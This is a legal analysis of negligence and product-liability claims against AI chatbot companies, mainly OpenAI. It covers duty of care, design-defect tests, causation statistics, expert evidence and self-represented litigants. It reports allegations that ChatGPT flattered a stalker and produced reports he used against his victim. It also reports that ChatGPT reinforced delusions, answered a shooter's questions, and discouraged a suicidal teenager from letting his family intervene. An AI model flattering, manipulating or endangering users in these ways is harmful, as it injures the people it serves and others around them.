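The certainty of the injury matters mainly when the harm is intangible. A death or a stroke is easy to establish, but someone who says ChatGPT made him delusional can expect more argument. In a suicide case, the connection between the company's conduct and the injury is close because the chatbot was talking to the man who died, although the company will argue that suicide was his own act.

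Ordinary carelessness does not carry enough moral blame to matter much. Groban's examples of conduct that does include knowing about a hidden danger and doing nothing, and profiting from a risk one has created. The defendant must also have had reasonable steps available. In *Gilead*, the safer product needed years of clinical trials and a regulator's approval, but a chatbot company can change its model overnight without anyone's approval.

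The company's best argument against a duty is the burden it would impose. In 2014 the same court refused to require Target to keep defibrillators in its shops. But in 2017 it held that the maker of a brand-name drug must warn even patients who take generic copies, partly because the maker already had to keep its label accurate. OpenAI already runs safeguards for users in crisis, so a duty to run them carefully is closer to the drug maker's duty. A badly defined duty could still make chatbots refuse to discuss grief. Even so, a judge would probably not make an exception to the duty of care here, and Keller's case for a duty is at least as good as the company's case against one.

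### When a user attacks someone else

The law generally does not require anyone to control another person or protect others from that person. A passer-by who overhears a murder plot has no legal duty to call the police. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), a case about a coach who sexually abused young athletes, the California Supreme Court explained that if the defendant did not create the risk, the claimant must first establish a duty from some other source, such as a special relationship. Courts can then use the *Rowland* factors to limit that duty, but not to create one.

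The best-known special relationship is between therapist and patient. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California that he was going to kill a young woman. The psychologist could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police questioned the patient and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Four years later it refused to extend the duty to a county that had released a young offender. He had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and he did so after his release.

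Claimants don't need to show a special relationship if the defendant created the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General*, the radio station's contest had prompted drivers to race, so the station had done more than fail to stop them from driving recklessly.

A third route is negligent entrustment, which means supplying something to a person who the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously. In 1997, Florida's highest court allowed such a claim against Kmart, which had sold a rifle to a drunk customer who then shot his former girlfriend.

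**Florida State University.** Phoenix Ikner, a student, is accused of killing two people and wounding six on the campus in April 2025. Elizabeth Mall, one of the injured, alleges that over several months he told ChatGPT he was lonely, bullied and depressed, discussed earlier school shootings and uploaded photographs of his guns. She says he asked how many victims would attract national attention and when the student union was busiest. ChatGPT answered that the union was busiest at weekday lunchtimes, and the shooting began just before noon on a Thursday. She says ChatGPT also advised him to seek therapy and twice referred him to a suicide hotline.

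*Tarasoff* is of little use to Mall because a Florida appeals court refused in 1991 to apply it even to a psychiatrist. A better precedent is *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), a case about a buried electric cable in which Florida's highest court held that a duty arises whenever a defendant's conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk". Under that rule, Mall would have to show that ChatGPT's answers increased the danger from a man who already had the guns.

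OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned. Mall answers that ChatGPT had all the information and "failed to connect the dots". But a company's staff may not know what is on its servers, and the messages she describes were mostly questions. PBS reports that the claimant in the first Florida suit faults OpenAI for not building guardrails that would alert someone to "a specific plan for imminent harm to the public". That claimant may have trouble showing that ChatGPT received a specific plan.

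The Canadian claimants say that OpenAI's staff did know. Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, and then herself. The number of claims reached 37 in September (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). The claimants call the company's failure to warn the authorities a "conscious decision" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026).

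Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss that month. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI argued on 7 December that it does not have the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist". OpenAI is probably right that a chatbot company is not a therapist, and a threat against a school may not identify a victim clearly enough for *Tarasoff* to apply.

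The company also said that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures are good evidence that the safeguards worked much of the time, but they also show how much warning OpenAI had. A federal judge has refused to keep all the conversations sealed, so the public may be able to judge which reading is fairer.

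Even if staff knew of the danger, that knowledge would not by itself create a duty of care. The claimants' best route to establishing one is to show that ChatGPT made the attack more likely. They say updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to obtain, which OpenAI disputes. The judge may also have to decide whether British Columbia's law applies instead of California's.

British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, and it too alleges that company leaders overruled their staff (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). The province could face a further problem under California law if its losses are purely financial. Judge Kuhl dismissed the school districts' negligence claims against social media companies in 2024, and a state appeals court refused to revive them in November (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

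**Doe v. OpenAI.** A woman suing as Jane Doe has the strongest facts of these claimants for establishing a duty of care. Her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, believed he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea. Doe (2026) alleges in *Complaint* that GPT-4o called him a "level 10 in sanity" and wrote pseudo-clinical reports about her, which he used to stalk and humiliate her. One report scored his integrity at 96 per cent and hers at 26 per cent. She has not seen his chat logs, so her account relies on material he sent her and on his emails with OpenAI.

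In August 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account. Doe alleges that an employee reviewed the account the next day, called the deactivation a mistake and restored it. In November she reported him to OpenAI. The company replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, did nothing. Police arrested him in January on charges that included communicating bomb threats. A court found him unfit to stand trial, and he was about to leave a mental health facility when she sued in April 2026.

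Her first claim is negligent entrustment. Like Kmart's clerk, OpenAI allegedly supplied a customer it could tell was dangerous, and by November it had his victim's name. The main legal difficulty is that entrustment cases have usually concerned physical things, such as guns and cars, and OpenAI can argue that restoring access to an online account is different.

On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI said it had already suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, which is hard to reconcile with what Doe says about her November report. Kahn's order was temporary and did not decide whether OpenAI owed Doe a duty of care.

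### Foreseeability and the privacy cost of monitoring

If a stranger finds a source of duty under California law, the company can still ask for a *Rowland* exception. It would argue that attacks are not foreseeable, since many people write about violence, including novelists, historians and angry teenagers, and hardly any of them commit it. Groban repeated an earlier court's warning that "with hindsight, everything is foreseeable". The stranger's physical injuries are certain enough, but their connection to the company's conduct is weaker than in a suicide case because someone else's crime comes between them. Under *Gilead*, however, an intervening act weakens the connection only if it is independent of the defendant's carelessness, and the stranger could argue that an attack the chatbot encouraged was not independent. The company's moral blame is greatest if its staff had read the threats.

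The company's case is strongest on the burden that a duty to warn would impose. OpenAI says that a small team reviews conversations in which its systems detect a plan to harm others, and that it may tell the police about an imminent threat. It says it does not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A broad duty to warn would lead companies to read more conversations and send police to more innocent people's homes. Some users might stop confiding in a chatbot that had been persuading them to get help. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* raised a similar objection about therapy.

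A court could limit the duty to threats that staff had already reviewed. This would require no new monitoring, but it would reward companies for not reviewing threats. The *Gilead* majority similarly feared that drug companies might avoid early research if claimants could use the results against them. Doe's case largely avoids this problem because she reported the danger herself. A duty to investigate a credible report from a named victim would involve reading one user's conversations.

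### Negligence without a defect

Product liability also covers bystanders, so strangers can sue without having to establish that the defendant owed them a duty of care. *Gilead* shows that product liability may also restrict what claimants can argue in negligence.

Gilead sold an HIV drug, TDF, that could damage the kidneys and bones. It had begun testing a similar drug, TAF, but stopped in 2004. Patients alleged that Gilead knew TAF was safer but held it back to protect its sales. They claimed that Gilead was negligent in delaying TAF, not that TDF was defective. An appeals court let the claim proceed.

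The California Supreme Court reversed that decision six to one, ending negligence claims by an estimated 24,000 patients (Stempel, 2026, *California Supreme Court Rules for Gilead*). Groban expressed "substantial doubt" that a drug manufacturer could ever be negligent in this way without a defect, but did not decide the point. He assumed that a broader duty might exist and used the *Rowland* factors to make an exception to it. Chief Justice Guerrero would have required a defect in every negligence claim against a manufacturer over its product.

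A claimant could easily bring the same kind of case against an AI company by alleging that it kept selling an old model while it had a safer one in testing. *Gilead* makes such a claim risky unless the old model was itself defective. *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers*, an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, argues that the court's reasoning depends heavily on TAF not having completed large-scale human testing or won approval. A safeguard that an AI company has already run on millions of users is much less speculative, so the ruling leaves room for argument.

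The decision also makes it risky for claimants to argue that a chatbot is a product. K.G.M. won her social media case in negligence without having to prove a defect. If Keller persuades a judge that the chatbot is a product, the company can cite *Gilead* to argue that she must prove a defect for her negligence claim too. She should plead both theories and avoid conceding, as Gilead's patients did, that the product was not defective.

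### The two tests for a design defect

In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the consumer expectation test, which depends on how safe ordinary users would expect a product to be. The test applies only when jurors can judge a product's basic safety from everyday experience. Jurors know that a car should not explode at a traffic light, but they need an expert to help them judge how its frame should behave in a particular kind of crash.

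Adam Raine's parents rely on this test, according to Ayanian. It suits them fairly well, because most people would expect a chatbot not to help a 16-year-old plan his death. It suits Keller less well, because some people trust a chatbot's medical answers and others assume that it makes mistakes. Kuhl had a similar worry about social media. If ChatGPT is a product, the Florida claimants have an advantage, because their state's highest court reaffirmed the test in 2015 and does not require proof of a safer alternative.

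Under the risk-benefit test, from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), jurors weigh how serious and how likely the danger was against the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design. Suppose a chatbot has 10 billion harmless conversations a year, and 200 users in crisis die or suffer serious injury after it encourages them. A proposed safeguard would recognise 80 per cent of the dangerous conversations, stop them and show a crisis line. It would prevent death or serious injury in a quarter of the conversations it stopped, or 40 cases a year. If jurors value preventing each case at $5 million, the benefit is $200 million a year.

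In this invented example, the safeguard costs $20 million a year to run, and each wrongly interrupted conversation costs the user $1 in time and annoyance. The result depends on the number of false alarms.

| Safeguard | False alarms | Benefit | Cost of false alarms | Running cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the conversation | 1 in 1,000 (10 million) | $200 million | $10 million | $20 million | $170 million gain |
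| Stops the conversation | 1 in 50 (200 million) | $200 million | $200 million | $20 million | $20 million loss |
| Shows a banner and lets the user continue | 1 in 50 (200 million) | $100 million | $20 million | $20 million | $60 million gain |

Leaving out the safeguard looks like a defect with the accurate detector but not with the poor one. The banner in the last row prevents only half as many injuries, but each false alarm costs 10 cents, so it is worth having even with the poor detector. A claimant may therefore do better by asking for a modest safeguard than for the one that would prevent the most injuries.

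The calculation leaves out users who feel rejected when the chatbot cuts them off. If that led to ten more injuries, the benefit would fall by $50 million. Nobody would know these numbers precisely, which helps claimants in California, where the burden of proof shifts to the company on this test. The company also has the data, but presenting them may hurt its case. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford after hearing that it had known of cheap ways to protect the Pinto's fuel tank. The trial judge cut the award to $3.5 million.

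### Proving that a safer design was available

Mall lists sixteen safeguards that she says were feasible, including detecting risk across several conversations, sending dangerous conversations to a human, and suspending accounts. Her lawyers will have to choose safeguards that would have changed what happened.

The best evidence that a safer design was feasible is often the company's own practice. Mall alleges that ChatGPT refused to discuss certain dangerous subjects until May 2024, when OpenAI published new rules for its models and began to relax the refusals. If she is right, the stricter version was a working alternative that OpenAI had already sold. She also points out that ChatGPT's memory is on by default, though users can turn it off.

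OpenAI's published safety rules can serve the same purpose, since a company that promises human review evidently thinks it is possible. But a company is not liable merely because it broke its own rule. If it were, companies would have reason to publish weaker rules.

Mall is less convincing when she cites the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 as proof that the company can adjust how agreeable a model is. OpenAI released that update about a week after the shooting, so it can't have influenced Ikner.

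The law also restricts evidence of later fixes, so that companies are not afraid to make them. In California's state courts, a claimant cannot use a repair made after the injury to prove negligence, but she can use it to prove strict liability under *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), where the manufacturer had switched a gearbox from aluminium to iron after an accident. Federal courts exclude later fixes as proof of either negligence or a defect, although a claimant may use them if the company denies that a safer design was feasible. The families in the San Francisco state proceeding could therefore show a jury later safeguards that the estate suing in federal court over Stein-Erik Soelberg's suicide might have to leave out.

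Neither rule excludes a fix made before the claimant's injury. Because companies update chatbots often, the same change can come after one claimant's injury but before another's. If OpenAI added a safeguard in June 2025, for example, the rules could exclude evidence of it in the Raines' case, but not in a case brought by someone injured that August.

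## Proving that the system caused the harm

Ruth Keller could prove that a defective chatbot gave her dangerous advice and still lose, because she must also prove that the advice led to her stroke. Courts often divide this question into general causation, which is whether something can cause this kind of harm in anybody, and specific causation, which is whether it caused this claimant's harm. Keller's doctors can easily establish general causation, since patients who stop taking anti-clotting medicine are known to have more strokes. Families who say that ChatGPT caused psychosis or suicide must rely on much newer research to establish it.

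### What the studies have found

Two large trials randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks, by text or by voice, for personal or impersonal conversations. The assignments had no significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

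Kirk, Davidson and colleagues did find an effect of design in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted the internal calculations of Llama, an openly available model, to make it warmer or colder, and 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. Users of the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and relied on the model more, by 2.7 points. The topic of conversation had a larger effect on reliance, which was 8.6 points higher among people who discussed emotional subjects than among those who discussed politics. Neither trial was designed to measure psychosis or suicide.

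There is better evidence that chatbots can strengthen false beliefs. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to work out a hidden rule while talking to a chatbot. Its default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of flattery or excessive agreement. A statistical model in *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fits such conversations far better when it allows chatbots to influence users' beliefs as well as users to influence chatbots. However, Moore and colleagues kept only logs that showed delusions, so the logs cannot show how common the problem is or whether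 those 19 people would have become deluded anyway.

Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that researchers classified 28 of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. In 64 per cent of those cases the chatbot had made existing symptoms worse, and it rarely started them. Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. About 16 would have fallen in that period if cases had been spread evenly over the study, but chatbot use and doctors' awareness of it were also growing. A Danish team found 38 apparent cases of harm among nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and said that its study did not document a direct causal link (Aarhus University's *New research*). Both teams searched patients' notes for words such as "ChatGPT", so they missed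 any case where nobody had written such a word. Neither team compared the rate of illness in users and non-users.

The evidence on suicidal thinking is weaker still. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7 per cent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. It also describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health, a result that would help a defendant. Nagata and colleagues conclude that current evidence does not point to AI directly causing suicidal thoughts or behaviour. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 202 adults with recent mental health problems. Those who had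 considered suicide in the past year reported more harmful chatbot behaviour. The chatbots may have made them worse, or people in crisis may raise subjects that chatbots handle badly.

### Getting an expert before the jury

A judge can exclude an expert who relies too heavily on studies like these. In federal court, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) made trial judges responsible for keeping out unreliable expert evidence. They consider whether others can test the expert's method, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate and how widely other experts accept it. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court added that a judge may reject an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. An expert who cited Kirk's 6-point rise in sadness as proof that chatbots cause suicide would leave such a gap.

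California's state judges, including the one in charge of the coordinated ChatGPT cases, apply *Sargon v. University of Southern California* (2012) to expert testimony. The expert in that case thought that a dental implant company with yearly profits of about $100,000 might have gone on to earn more than $1 billion. The California Supreme Court held that the trial judge was right to exclude him. Judges must exclude speculation, but they may not choose between two experts whose reasoning is sound.

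The families' most useful precedent may be the litigation over Neurontin, an epilepsy drug. The Food and Drug Administration had combined 199 trials of eleven such drugs and found that suicidal thoughts or behaviour were about 1.8 times as common in patients taking them as in patients taking a placebo. In 2009 a federal judge in Massachusetts let the claimants' experts testify on general causation, although the figure was an average for all eleven drugs. No comparable set of trials exists for chatbots, and no ethics board would let researchers assign suicidal people to a version they believed to be dangerous. But AI companies change their models on known dates and sometimes test two versions on different users at the same time. A company's records might show whether signs of crisis became more common after a change.

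### How many deaths to expect anyway

The lawyers who asked for coordination put ChatGPT's weekly American users at 67.7 million in August 2025, in a petition reproduced in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The official US suicide rate, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, is about 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and its users were otherwise like the rest of the population, the expected number of suicides among them would be:

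67,700,000 × 14 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 9,500 a year

That is about 180 deaths a week. The estimate is rough, because users' ages differ from the population's and the same people do not use ChatGPT every week. Some of those who died would have talked to ChatGPT about suicide. Varadarajan and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If that share holds for Americans, about 100,000 of them have such conversations each week.

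A few dozen lawsuits therefore cannot show whether ChatGPT has raised the suicide rate. A 5 per cent increase in users' risk would mean about 470 more deaths a year, which a researcher could easily miss in the national figures.

### From a group's risk to one person's injury

Suppose a good study found 21 suicides a year per 100,000 heavy users of a chatbot, and 14 per 100,000 among similar people who did not use it. Seven of the 21 deaths would not have happened without the chatbot. If a family knows only that their son was a heavy user, the chance that the chatbot caused his death is 7 in 21, or one in three. In general, this chance is (RR − 1) ÷ RR. RR is the relative risk, which is the first rate divided by the second, or 1.5 in this example.

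| Relative risk | Deaths per 100,000 users | Extra deaths | Chance that the chatbot caused a given death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 16.8 | 2.8 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 21 | 7 | 33% |
| 2 | 28 | 14 | 50% |
| 3 | 42 | 28 | 67% |

A claimant must show that causation is more likely than not, so some courts look for a relative risk above 2. The Ninth Circuit did so in 1995, after the Supreme Court sent *Daubert* back to it. The families in that case blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects, and their experts could not show that the drug more than doubled the risk. No published study appears to give a relative risk for suicide among chatbot users, so families suing over such a suicide would lose if they had to meet this test today.

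The formula can also mislead because it assumes that the exposure never prevents the harm. In a group where 1,000 people would otherwise have died by suicide, a chatbot might talk 200 of them out of it and push 200 others into it. The relative risk would be exactly 1 and the formula would give zero, yet the chatbot would have caused a fifth of the deaths. An average can likewise hide a large danger to a few people, such as those in the early stages of psychosis.

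Evidence about the individual claimant can make up for weak statistical evidence. New Jersey's highest court held in 1992 that a relative risk below 2 may be enough if the claimant's own history makes other causes less likely. In *Cooper v. Takeda* (2015), the claimant had bladder cancer after taking a diabetes drug, and the trial judge threw out a $6.5 million verdict because the claimant's expert had not ruled out every other cause. A California appeals court restored the verdict. The studies in that case showed a relative risk above 2, but the court also said that a claim does not fail merely because another cause is possible.

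California's "substantial factor" test helps claimants who were already ill, because it allows a harm to have several substantial causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose mania came from drugs, and whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. A jury could hold a chatbot company partly responsible in a case like this, unless it thought he would have been just as ill without the chatbot. The Vanderbilt finding that chatbots mostly worsen existing symptoms is therefore less damaging to claimants than it sounds, though it may reduce their compensation, since the company would owe money only for the worsening.

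The formula can help Keller. If her medicine prevents about two-thirds of strokes, as warfarin does in people with a common type of irregular heartbeat, stopping it triples her risk. The chance that stopping caused her stroke is then 67 per cent. But she must also show that she stopped because of the chatbot. If jurors put that chance at 70 per cent, the company could point out that the chance of both being true is only 47 per cent. Jurors rarely multiply probabilities like this, and Keller can raise the 70 per cent figure with evidence that she took her pills faithfully until the chatbot's replies changed.

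### When suicide breaks the chain

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causation, so someone who had earlier injured the person was not liable for the death. Under *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), California's main ruling on the point, a careless defendant is liable if the injury left the person unable to control an impulse to suicide, but not if the person understood the act and could have resisted. A defendant who meant to cause serious distress is liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the death.

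The other main exception applies where the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide, as a psychiatric hospital does. The patient's suicide doesn't excuse the hospital, because that is what the hospital had a duty to prevent. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to extend the duty to pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man. An AI company will compare its chatbot to those pastors. The families can answer that they accuse ChatGPT of making things worse, not just of failing to help.

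They can also argue that suicide is the danger that made the design defective. Under a widely accepted principle, a defendant cannot escape liability just because another person's act brought about the danger it should have guarded against. This argument is strong where a chatbot encouraged a user who had said he was suicidal. It is weaker where the user had mentioned only loneliness, and the company would then rely on *Tate*.

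### Two readings of Adam Raine's conversations

Adam Raine's parents quote his conversations with ChatGPT at length in their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025). He began using it for schoolwork in September 2024, told it about his anxiety and emptiness that autumn, and died on 11 April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, offered to draft a farewell note, and told him he did not "owe" them his survival.

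The most important allegations for causation are about what was keeping him alive. He told ChatGPT that he acted and lived for his family. Later, when he said he felt close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans so that somebody would stop him, it allegedly urged him not to. If that is accurate, jurors could find, without needing a relative risk, that his family might have stepped in if not for a particular reply.

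OpenAI answered in November 2025 that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT about significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began several years before he used it. OpenAI argued that he had broken its terms of use as well.

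Each point could help either side. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts suggest that he might have died anyway, but they also made careless replies more dangerous, and he had told ChatGPT about them. The 100 referrals are evidence that OpenAI took some care. But the parents already allege that ChatGPT sometimes added "perfunctory" crisis resources and then continued the conversation, and they can ask why it did so after detecting the danger so often. The terms of use are OpenAI's weakest point on causation, because Adam's breach of them doesn't explain his death. They matter more to the argument that he misused the product or was partly at fault, but a company that offers a chatbot to teenagers can foresee that some will ignore its terms.

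### What a chat log can prove

A complete log shows what each side wrote and when, so it can establish that the chatbot raised a subject before the user did. Because it does not show what the user believed, whom he spoke to that evening, or what he would have done if the chatbot had stopped, families also need medical records, messages to friends and witnesses. The University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford have planned a study comparing patients' logs with their treatment records, which might help experts learn how to combine the two (UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*).

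Short extracts are easy to attack, as OpenAI's phrase "full reading" shows, and few jurors will read thousands of messages. An expert could have another AI model classify all of them, as Moore and colleagues did. The researchers checked 560 of the model's classifications by hand, and their agreement with it scored 0.57, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.61. A judge applying *Daubert* would want to know how such errors affect the result.

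### Rerunning a retired model

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. If the company still has the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), an expert can run the model again and test a safer design on the claimant's conversation. The expert would restore the model's full input for a disputed reply, including the earlier messages, saved memories and the company's hidden instructions. Because models choose words partly at random, the expert would generate the reply perhaps 1,000 times, then do the same with a safeguard in place.

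Suppose 300 of the replies are harmful without the safeguard and 15 with it. The relative risk is 20, and by the same formula there is a 95 per cent chance that the safeguard would have prevented the harmful reply. This is far stronger evidence than surveys could provide. But it is evidence about only one reply, and the user's next message in the log responds to words that the safer version might never have written. To assess the rest of the conversation, the expert would have to simulate the user, and a simulation is poor evidence of what a real teenager would have done.

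Testing a newer model instead would be easier but less convincing. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that GPT-5 did better than ChatGPT's free version, although all three versions tested often replied inappropriately. Two models can differ in hundreds of ways, so the comparison does not show which change mattered. Kirk's method, which alters one trait and leaves the rest of the model largely unchanged, would be a better test of whether agreeableness was the cause, but it requires the model's weights.

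Keller's lawyers should therefore write to the company as soon as they can and ask it to keep:

- the weights of the exact version she used, with software that can still run them
- the hidden instructions, saved memories and settings for each conversation
- any risk scores from automated safety systems, and notes by staff who reviewed her account
- results of trials that compared versions on live users.

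Both sides must preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. A company can store an old model cheaply, even if running it is expensive, because the weights fit on a few hard drives. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. If a defendant loses electronic records that nobody can replace, a federal judge may order measures to repair the damage. The judge must find that the company meant to deprive the other side of the records before telling jurors to assume they were unfavourable, and that intent is hard to prove when the deletion was routine.

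Users' privacy is a reason to limit what a company must preserve. In May 2025 a judge in the New York copyright cases ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and the company protested that this broke its promises to users. The order stopped applying to new conversations that September. A preservation letter limited to one account and one model raises a much smaller privacy problem. Keller has to preserve evidence too. OpenAI ordinarily erases a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it, so a claimant who deletes a painful chat history may destroy the best evidence in the case.

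## Bringing the case without a lawyer

To prove that the chatbot's advice led to her stroke, Ruth Keller needs a stroke specialist, someone who can test the retired model, and the company's own records. She can't pay for all of that herself, so she needs a lawyer who will advance the costs in return for a share of whatever she wins. Even a lawyer who believes her account could turn her down.

### When a case pays for itself

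A lawyer paid out of winnings comes out ahead, on average, only if:

chance of success × damages × fee share > cost of the case

In American injury cases, the lawyer's fee is often between a third and 40 per cent of the money recovered. If the client loses, the lawyer usually bears the whole cost of the case, including their own time and the experts' bills. The figures in this table are invented.

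| Claim | Damages | Chance of success | Fee share | Expected fee | Cost | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A young man's death | $8 million | 20% | 40% | $640,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
| Keller's stroke, sued alone | $700,000 | 20% | 40% | $56,000 | $500,000 | No |
| Keller's stroke, with shared costs | $700,000 | 20% | 40% | $56,000 | $50,000 | Barely |

Keller's damages figure already includes a 30 per cent deduction for her own share of the blame. On these numbers, the lawyer's fee would be $280,000, so a lawyer would lose money on her case even if she were certain to win. The dead man's family has a larger loss than she does, but no better evidence. However, a teenager who survives and needs nursing care for fifty years may be owed more than the family of a pensioner who died.

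The third row shows why a firm that refuses a lone claimant may accept the same person as one of fifty. The same experts and document searches then serve every client. A defendant can make firms less willing to take cases by making each one more expensive, as the tobacco companies did for decades.

Lawyers in the ChatGPT litigation have represented survivors as well as the families of people who died. Three of the first eight coordinated suits were for survivors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), and so were two of the three suits that Tech Justice Law announced in October 2026. A campaign group can take a case for the rule it might produce, and a private firm may accept a loss on an early case if it expects many more clients.

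The parents of Zane Shamblin also had lawyers, although McGuireWoods describes them as suing "pro se", the American term for representing oneself. The coordination petition in the Superior Court of California file names lawyers from Tech Justice Law, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Lanier Law Firm. Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* lists the same three organisations.

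Legal aid offices are unlikely to take these cases. The Legal Services Corporation funds civil legal aid for Americans on low incomes. It reported in 2022 that it received 1.9 million requests for help a year and that half got none (Bayles, 2026, *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*). The offices it funds can generally take a claim for damages only after private lawyers have refused it, and they would still have to pay for experts.

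### Paul Hebert's complaint

On 6 May 2026 Paul Hebert sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in a 54-page complaint he wrote himself. Hebert founded the AI Recovery Collective and has written a book about dependency. He says he spent months approaching firms that represent other claimants in the coordinated proceeding and that none took him on, according to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*.

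He alleges that ChatGPT harmed him psychologically between March and August 2025. The worst episode, which he calls the "Bunker Incident", came in May, when GPT-4o allegedly gave him explicit instructions to lock down his home while he had a gun. Between June and August he sent OpenAI four written notices about suicide, and he says it answered none of them. He also asked for the data the company held on him. He says it acknowledged the request within 43 seconds but had not fulfilled it more than four months later.

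Hebert makes six claims: strict liability for a defective design and for failure to warn, negligence on the same two grounds, unfair competition, and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The families who have lawyers plead most of the same claims. His best evidence may be the four notices, since a company that ignores a user's reports of danger will struggle to argue that it could not have known. But he sent them after the May incident, so they can support a claim only for what happened later.

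Nobody has published the firms' reasons for declining. The arithmetic above could explain their decision, because Hebert survived and a jury might value purely psychological harm at much less than a death. He would also need an expert to separate the effects of ChatGPT from those of everything else in his life that spring.

Hebert filed the suit as related to the coordinated proceeding, but that does not make it part of the proceeding. Someone has to ask the judge in charge to add it. Even lawyers have had trouble with this step. Shortly before the January hearing, the lawyers seeking coordination emailed the court a spreadsheet that included a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton. Judge Murphy left her case out of his order because he had no indication that anyone had given proper notice of it, though he said the next judge could consider it. As of early December 2026, no ruling in Hebert's case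 or order adding it to the proceeding appears to have been published.

### What judges will overlook

The main federal rule that protects people like Hebert comes from two prisoners' cases. In *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), an Illinois inmate said that guards had put him in solitary confinement, where sleeping on the floor made an old foot injury worse. The Supreme Court revived his suit, holding his complaint to "less stringent standards than formal pleadings drafted by lawyers". In *Erickson v. Pardus* (2007), the Court also revived a Colorado prisoner's claim over his hepatitis C treatment, which lower courts had dismissed for describing the harm too vaguely.

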